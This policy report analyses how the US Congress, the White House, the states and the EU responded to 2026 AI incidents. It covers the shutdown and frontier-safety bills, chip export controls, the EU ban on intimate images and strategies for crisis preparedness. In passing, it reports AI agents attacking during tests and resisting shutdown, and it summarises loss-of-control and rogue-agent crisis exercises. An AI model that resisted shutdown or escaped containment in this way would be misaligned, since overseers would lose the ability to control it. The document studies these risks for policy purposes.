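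President Trump opposed binding rules throughout. His order of 2 June invited companies to submit models for government review but explicitly ruled out mandatory licences or permits, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later, WLRN reports, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

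On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. AP reports that the accord left room for later regulation, but that Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord could either help or hinder legislation in Congress. Companies that have accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that the audits required by the FRONTIER Act are unworkable. But Kingdon's policy windows also close when a problem appears to have been fixed. A signing ceremony with six chief executives can easily create that appearance, even though no regulator can punish a company that withdraws from the accord.

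### Elections, committees and preemption

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their congressional vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

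The poll shows only a weak mandate for rules on rogue agents, because it counted voters angry about electricity bills together with voters who feared losing control of AI. The Senate's first move after the election was a 73 to 25 vote on 9 November to advance a permitting bill that includes protections for customers whose electricity bills might rise because of data centres. A September AP-NORC poll, in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, is somewhat better evidence of concern about the technology itself.

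Democrats will also need Republican votes despite their new majorities. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so they will have to win over four Republican senators. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 30 House Republicans.

Democrats spent part of November arguing over who should write the law, including whether the House needed a select committee on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the vote for Senate Democratic leader to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position. As long as no single committee can handle a broad AI bill, its sponsors will have to split it up again or persuade several chairs.

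The disagreement over preemption is about how far federal law should override state law. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also wanted wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as caucus chair, also rejects a federal law that limits what states can do. He was drafting his own bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

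Preemption was the main thing companies stood to gain from the original bargain. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of a technology trade association asked for one national standard that companies could follow in every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against the freeze. If Trahan drops preemption, she may win over people like Fiefia but lose Republicans in Washington, whose votes she needs.

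Members of Congress also kept introducing new bills. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model before release. That would help with a model whose users might turn it against a power grid, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which attacked during the company's own tests.

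### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress moved much faster on exports of AI chips. Some members had argued for years, without success, for stricter limits on sales to China. In 2025 they tried to add the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, to the annual defence bill, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed.

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to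 tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that two days later Senator Tim Scott became the last leader to approve adding three chip bills to the defence bill.

One of the bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track exported chips, and the third covers chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet passed the defence package as of 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

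Five weeks after the scandal, the chip bills were almost certain to pass, while the shutdown bill stayed in committee for more than four months. The chip bills' sponsors had text ready and a larger bill to put it in. Trump had already spoken against selling Blackwell chips to China, so they were not asking him to change his position. According to The Business Times, Republicans also had a reason to settle the terms before losing their majorities in January. The shutdown bill has a text too, but it lacks comparable support from the president. The chip bills restrict exports and would not make American developers test or contain their agents any better.

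### The states and the European Union

State laws on frontier AI mostly predate the breach. California's SB 53 took effect in January. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that Illinois legislators passed their law, SB 315, before Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft. By September Saxena could list Illinois, California and New York as states with frontier safety laws. California legislators have to introduce most bills by February, so most of the AI bills that reached Governor Newsom in September 2026 also began before the breach, although members could amend them until the end of August.

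Before the summer, some states had weakened or dropped similar measures. On 12 February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's proposed AI Transparency Act was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 law with one that mainly requires companies to give notice. A privacy group complained that the new version removes important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

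The European Union could question developers under a law it had already passed. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's model rules happened to take effect twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, though the European Parliament had voted for them more than two years before the breach. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer its questions or gives false answers. A request for information does not stop a dangerous model, but a regulator that can compel answers is better placed to get information than METR, which needed OpenAI's invitation.

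### The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images

Governments acted more decisively against a narrower harm, the use of AI to undress people in photographs. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to do this. Many of the victims were women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some were children. X restricted the feature in January, and later that month the European Commission opened an investigation under its law on online platforms.

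In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its duties. The proposal did not cover intimate images. In March 2026, after the Grok scandal, the European Parliament and the member states both added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. They agreed on the final law in May, it entered into force in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

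Several conditions from the start of this report held at once. The harm was easy to notice because victims could show what users had made, and legislators did not need to understand how a model works to recognize it. They already had a bill in progress, and few companies wanted to defend the product in public. The ban still came about eleven months after the images began to spread, long after X had restricted the feature, so it does more for future victims than it did for those of January.

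The same law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. European legislators added a specific rule against a harm they had seen, while delaying broader rules against less visible harms.

A sympathetic cause was not enough to get a bill through Congress quickly. On 13 January, while the Grok scandal was in the news, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate.

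### No action, late action or wrong action?

| Measure | Origin | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure | In committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 4 June | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate bill | Thune and Klobuchar's bill of 2023 | No final agreement |
| American AI Security Act | Announced in September, after the breach | In committee |
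| White House accord | September, after the breach | Signed, but voluntary |
| Chip controls | Proposals from before the breach | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed before the June draft | Law |
| EU ban on intimate images | Added after the Grok scandal | In force |

By early December, Congress had not yet placed any binding duty on AI developers in response to the breaches. Only four and a half months had passed, which is a short time compared with some earlier responses. The reporting law after SolarWinds took 15 months and the oil spill law took 17, though the bank rescue took 18 days and the PATRIOT Act took 45. The breaches resemble SolarWinds more than Lehman's collapse, because most of the damage was done out of public view before anyone in Congress heard of it.

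Some delay is already certain. If Trump signed the Kill Switch Act on 3 January, the last day of this Congress, the first rules would be due in early April, more than eight months after OpenAI's disclosure. Whether the delay matters depends on what agents do in the meantime. Companies can fix their own test environments without a law, and OpenAI promised to fix its own. The European Commission can now demand information from OpenAI, but no American federal statute specifically requires the company to show that the fix works.

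The June order against Anthropic is still the clearest case of wrong action. A rushed Kill Switch Act might have been a less obvious mistake. If Congress had passed it in July, members could have believed they had dealt with the breach, even though the exclusion for testing made it unclear whether the law would apply to the next one.

### Deliberation or a closing window

People who think Congress is right to take its time can point to events since July. METR corrected the early accounts of why the agents attacked, and a law passed in July would have relied on those accounts. Trahan's revision adds audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems, which neither bill covered specifically in July. Lieu will help set the House agenda from January. Nat Purser, who campaigns for audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next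 Congress.

However, every bill that has not passed by 3 January expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The bipartisan partnership behind the FRONTIER Act may not last once the bill is rewritten. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the June draft had already drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In December, AP found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, two and a half years after the breach.

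Deliberation should improve a bill's text, and here the record is mixed. Trahan's revision is substantive. But another subject displaced the Senate committee's markup, the House lost seven weeks to an election campaign, and the arguments over committees and state law predate the breach and do not depend on its facts. The scope of the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing had been unclear since the day the bill was introduced and was still unsettled in late November. If Lieu reintroduces the bill in 2027 with the same exclusion, it will be hard to argue that the delay helped it.

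### What a shock without deaths can predict

Congress's failure to pass a law after the breaches does not show that it would also fail after a disaster. Suppose that Congress is equally likely to be responsive or blocked. A responsive Congress passes a law after 50 percent of mild shocks and 95 percent of severe ones, while a blocked Congress passes one after 10 percent of mild shocks and 70 percent of severe ones. If a mild shock produces no law, the probability that Congress is blocked rises from 50 to 64 percent. But the chance of a law after a severe shock falls only from about 83 to 79 percent, because even a blocked Congress usually passes a law after a severe shock.

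The inference is stronger if the same obstacles would hold after a disaster. If a blocked Congress passed a law after only 20 percent of severe shocks, the chance would fall from about 58 to 47 percent. These numbers are invented, and the earlier sections include cases where obstacles held and cases where they gave way. The attacks of 11 September overcame objections that had stopped surveillance bills for years, but the murder of 20 children at Sandy Hook did not overcome the objections to background checks. A disaster can also break a deadlock without killing anyone, as the grounding of the Exxon Valdez did after fourteen years.

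A worse AI disaster would differ from the breaches in more than the number of victims. Bereaved families might lobby for years, as they did after the Boeing crashes, and a president who had called the danger a hoax would have to explain himself. The disaster might also have a different cause. If someone released a pathogen with a chatbot's help, a bill about agents that resist shutdown would be of little use, even if Congress had improved it greatly.

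The June order may be a better guide to the first days of such a crisis than anything Congress did. The Commerce Department acted when no deaths had been reported, under a law written for another purpose. After a disaster, officials would face far more pressure to act immediately. They would probably use the same power unless Congress had by then authorized time-limited orders like those in the FRONTIER Act.

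## Preparing in advance for a later decision

A government that postpones a tailored AI measure can spend money in the meantime on preparing to adopt it quickly and well. Similarly, the firm with an empty plot beside its factory can get planning permission and commission drawings before it knows whether orders will rise. In the model, preparation can raise p, the chance that the government acts once the threat proves real, and f, the share of the benefit that a late law secures.

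### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI set out this middle course in *Radical Optionality*, an essay of April 2026. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
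2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The case for preparing early depends most on the fourth assumption, because if this capacity could be built quickly, a government could hire experts when it needed them. Winter and Bullock argue that it takes time to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design powers that are both flexible and lawful. The slow rollout of CIRCIA supports their argument. Britain is a partial counterexample, because its AI Safety Institute published test results for five models in May 2024, about a year after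 the government set up the task force that became the institute. A government that pays for it can apparently learn to test models fairly quickly, but legal duties take longer to put in place.

Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give governments more information. A transparency duty would require companies to publish facts about their models, and a reporting duty would require them to give an agency information that is too sensitive to publish. Winter and Bullock would leave reporting to the federal government, because few states can handle such material securely. They say the reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. This understates the work of preparing the reports, but they also note that no AI company objected to the basic idea. They would add independent audits later.

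They also want a federal law to protect whistleblowers, because an employee can see a serious danger at a company that is breaking no law. For example, they think a developer could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. SB 53's new protection for people who disclose catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect disclosures to an agency about substantial and specific dangers to public safety.

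Flexible authority includes letting an agency decide which models a rule covers. SB 1047 would have written a training-cost threshold of $100 million into the statute. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. That figure leaves out earlier research, but an agency could have responded to it without a new law. On hiring, Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more experts than today's rules require, and to keep a reserve of industry specialists to call on in an emergency.

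The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They argue that the stakes justify paying for a measure even if it has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. But a possible harm great enough to justify almost any public spending might also justify an imperfect rule now. They answer that restrictions, unlike spending, could sacrifice AI's benefits, which may be as large as its dangers, since AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. This is a good argument against licensing every powerful model, but a weaker one against a narrow duty that places little burden on developers.

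### Draft agreements and crisis exercises

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House apply similar thinking to international agreements. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. These drafts would settle the scope, main duties and wording, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty for later. The text would be modular, so negotiators could pick the parts that fit the event. They cite as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly for cooling. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed.

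The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can stay usable while its supporters wait for political agreement. However, it amended the Montreal Protocol, a working treaty that every country had joined, and no sudden disaster preceded it. AI has no such treaty to amend, and negotiators would postpone the questions that divide the United States and China.

Wilkinson and colleagues also propose agreeing on "red lines", or unacceptable risks, in advance. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as a duty to warn other countries if someone used AI to design a biological weapon. They would also give national AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in crises and set up emergency channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. China may be open to some of this. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for technical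 monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and finds that China's approach to emergencies fits well with the tiered safety measures that AI companies plan in advance.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises to find out what officials would lack in an AI crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing cyberattacks by criminals who used a fictional AI model backed by the officials' own government. With no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. When a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards,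 they lost the leverage they had held over a single developer.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes American exercises in which a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants had to advise the president before they knew who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they favoured an assertive response to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so a plan written for one cause could do harm if the other was responsible. They found some "no-regret" steps that would help in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

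*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. It finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that developers rehearse escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. The Hugging Face breach came a year later, and the two House bills that followed still define an incident in different ways.

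The exercises are better evidence of what people would want in a crisis than of what would work. Each American session lasted two hours, and about two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The rest included current and former senior officials. Still, participants asked for a plan made beforehand and for independent technical advice, both of which officials and legislators lacked in past crises.

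### Getting a proposal to the people who decide

gabsherm argues that AI safety advocates already have proposals, and that what they lack is positioning. Several research groups have written testimony and draft frameworks, but in a crisis a committee chair will call people she already trusts. The post therefore recommends spending years getting to know legislative staff, and circulating proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. Advocates should also spread a clear account of the problem beforehand, so that industry talking points do not fill the gap.

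The post offers this as a hypothesis to test. The PATRIOT Act, the bank rescue and CIRCIA support it, because people with access wrote the early text of all three. The AI Kill Switch Act is a reason not to expect too much, because it stayed in committee for months even though its sponsors sat in Congress and had a draft ready. Having access and a draft ready may do more to determine which proposal a willing legislature adopts than to get an unwilling one to act.

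### How much preparation has to change

In the usual example, with a 20 percent chance of a real threat (q = 0.2), a benefit of 100 and a cost of 10, waiting unprepared is worth 6 if p is 0.5 and f is 0.7. Suppose the government spends 2 on preparation, and this raises p to 0.8 and f to 0.9:

Value of prepared waiting = 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 − 10) − 2 = 10.8

That is slightly more than the 10 we would get by acting now with a perfect design, and early designs are rarely perfect. But the figures are invented, and the result depends on how much preparing in advance changes p and f.

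| Effect of preparation | p | f | Value after spending 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| A better law, but no more likely to pass | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| A likelier law, but no better | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| Half of each improvement | 0.65 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Both improvements in full | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10.8 |

If preparation improves the law but doesn't make it more likely to pass, the government only recovers what it spent. This is a real possibility, since early drafts of past crisis laws seem to have influenced what the laws contained more than whether they passed. In that case, the government should stick to cheap preparation, such as drafting.

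A larger threat raises the value of preparation, but it raises the value of early action more. If the benefit is 1,000, preparation raises the value of waiting from 69 to about 140. Even then, acting now is better if the early design would secure more than about 75 percent of the benefit. For a possible catastrophe, preparing instead of acting therefore makes sense only if early rules would be quite poor or would cost far more than the 10 assumed here.

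### Will anyone pay for it, and will it last?

Preparation also needs political will. Congress has not yet passed the reporting duties that Winter and Bullock regard as nearly costless. They also complain that Congress treats bills to create a federal testing programme as mere messaging. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about their feasibility.

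Advocates of preparation can reply that it needs less political will than restriction does, because it imposes smaller losses on anyone who might lobby against it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends regular exercises and contingency plans, which agencies can start without a new law. It presents them to a government that dislikes regulation as a way to avoid a disaster that would turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Bullock makes a similar appeal to companies, which may prefer a competent regulator with a targeted rule if the public suddenly demands action. These arguments could get plans written, but they have not been enough to get new duties through Congress.

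The next government may also dismantle whatever this one builds. The Commerce Department abandoned its reporting rule after Trump revoked Biden's order. His administration also dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major cyberattacks. According to gabsherm, the board was in the middle of an investigation at the time. In the example, if a later government undid the preparation completely, the money would be lost and waiting would be worth only 4. Preparing would be better than simply waiting if the chance of this were below about 71 percent, but it would be better than a perfect early law only if the chance were below about 12 percent.

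One way to preserve this capacity is to write it into a statute, as Winter and Bullock propose for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the votes for this are hard to get. Another is to spread it among agencies, states, universities and allied governments. Officials who have learned to investigate AI incidents keep that skill if their office closes, and a published draft remains available to later legislators.

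### Plans for the wrong crisis, and endless planning

Nobody knows which AI crisis to prepare for, and a plan for one kind may be useless in another. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines several plausible scenarios, following fields such as counterterrorism, where planners prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. Modular drafts and no-regret steps serve the same purpose. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in RAND's series, lists better biological surveillance among the capabilities to build, which would also help against a natural outbreak. But a general plan fits no event exactly, so officials still have to adapt it under pressure and f stays below 1.

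Preparation can also become an excuse for never deciding. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate if and when the need becomes clear, but they do not specify what evidence would make it clear or who would judge. An industry that opposes every binding rule can sincerely support more research indefinitely. CNAS considers a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many risks because effective safeguards take time to develop.

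The remedy is to decide in advance what date or condition will end the waiting, since without one it is hard to tell preparation from postponement. CNAS recommends that the White House's science office plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Congress could improve on this by setting a date for judging whether they have failed, or by making the requirements take effect automatically once a set condition is met. Winter and Bullock themselves mention such conditional rules as a form of flexibility.

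### Powers that could be abused and harms that cannot be undone

Libertarians may object that preparation gives officials new powers and trusts them not to invent reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that he cannot rule out abuse. But he and Winter argue in their essay that most of the powers they recommend are hard to use against anyone, since receiving safety reports or employing good engineers does not give an agency the power to shut a company down. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

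This reply leaves a gap, because a government prepared this way might learn of a dangerous model within a day and still lack a suitable power to stop it. Wilkinson and colleagues would add contingency powers under judicial control, which fills the gap but brings back part of the risk. The best compromise is probably an order that requires specific findings and expires after a few weeks, like the provisional one in the FRONTIER Act, because it gives a legislature time to decide and leaves the policy open.

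Some harms happen too quickly for prepared measures to be adopted in time. Many participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread through the world's networks. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. In the example, suppose some real threats do all their damage before a legislature can act, and it then passes nothing. Prepared waiting is worse than a perfect early law if more than about 6 percent of real threats are like this, and worse than an early law that secures 80 percent of the benefit if more than about 38 percent are. Preparation does not adequately address these threats unless it includes protection that is in place before the harm occurs, such as backup systems for power and water.

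### Which measures can wait

| Measure | What a government would learn by waiting | What it could lose | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Little | The warning on which later decisions depend | Enact now |
| Expert staff, exercises and resilient infrastructure | Little | Time needed to build them | Pay for now |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Some technical detail | Control over the weights, permanently | Start now and update |
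| Power to order a short halt | How best to define the danger | The days in which a halt would help | Enact a narrow version now |
| Licences for new models | Which tests predict danger | Less, if officials can order a short halt | Draft now, decide later |
| International limits | Whether countries can check compliance | The chance to use a crisis, if no text exists | Draft in modules |

Several of these preparations are new laws, so preparing is itself a form of action. It means enacting broad measures now and postponing the tailored measures whose design would improve most with evidence. Postponing a tailored measure is safest if the harm would build up gradually or if officials could temporarily stop it. Licensing is better suited to postponement than weight security, because a bad licensing rule could block many useful models and no later law can recover stolen weights.

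Open-weight models are the hardest case because publication cannot be reversed. Governments could learn a great deal by waiting, because researchers disagree about how much danger a published model adds and how much its openness helps defenders. A government unwilling to restrict publication could at least require the developer of a very capable model to test it and notify an agency some weeks before publishing the weights. If the tests found a serious danger, officials could order a short halt before the weights were released.
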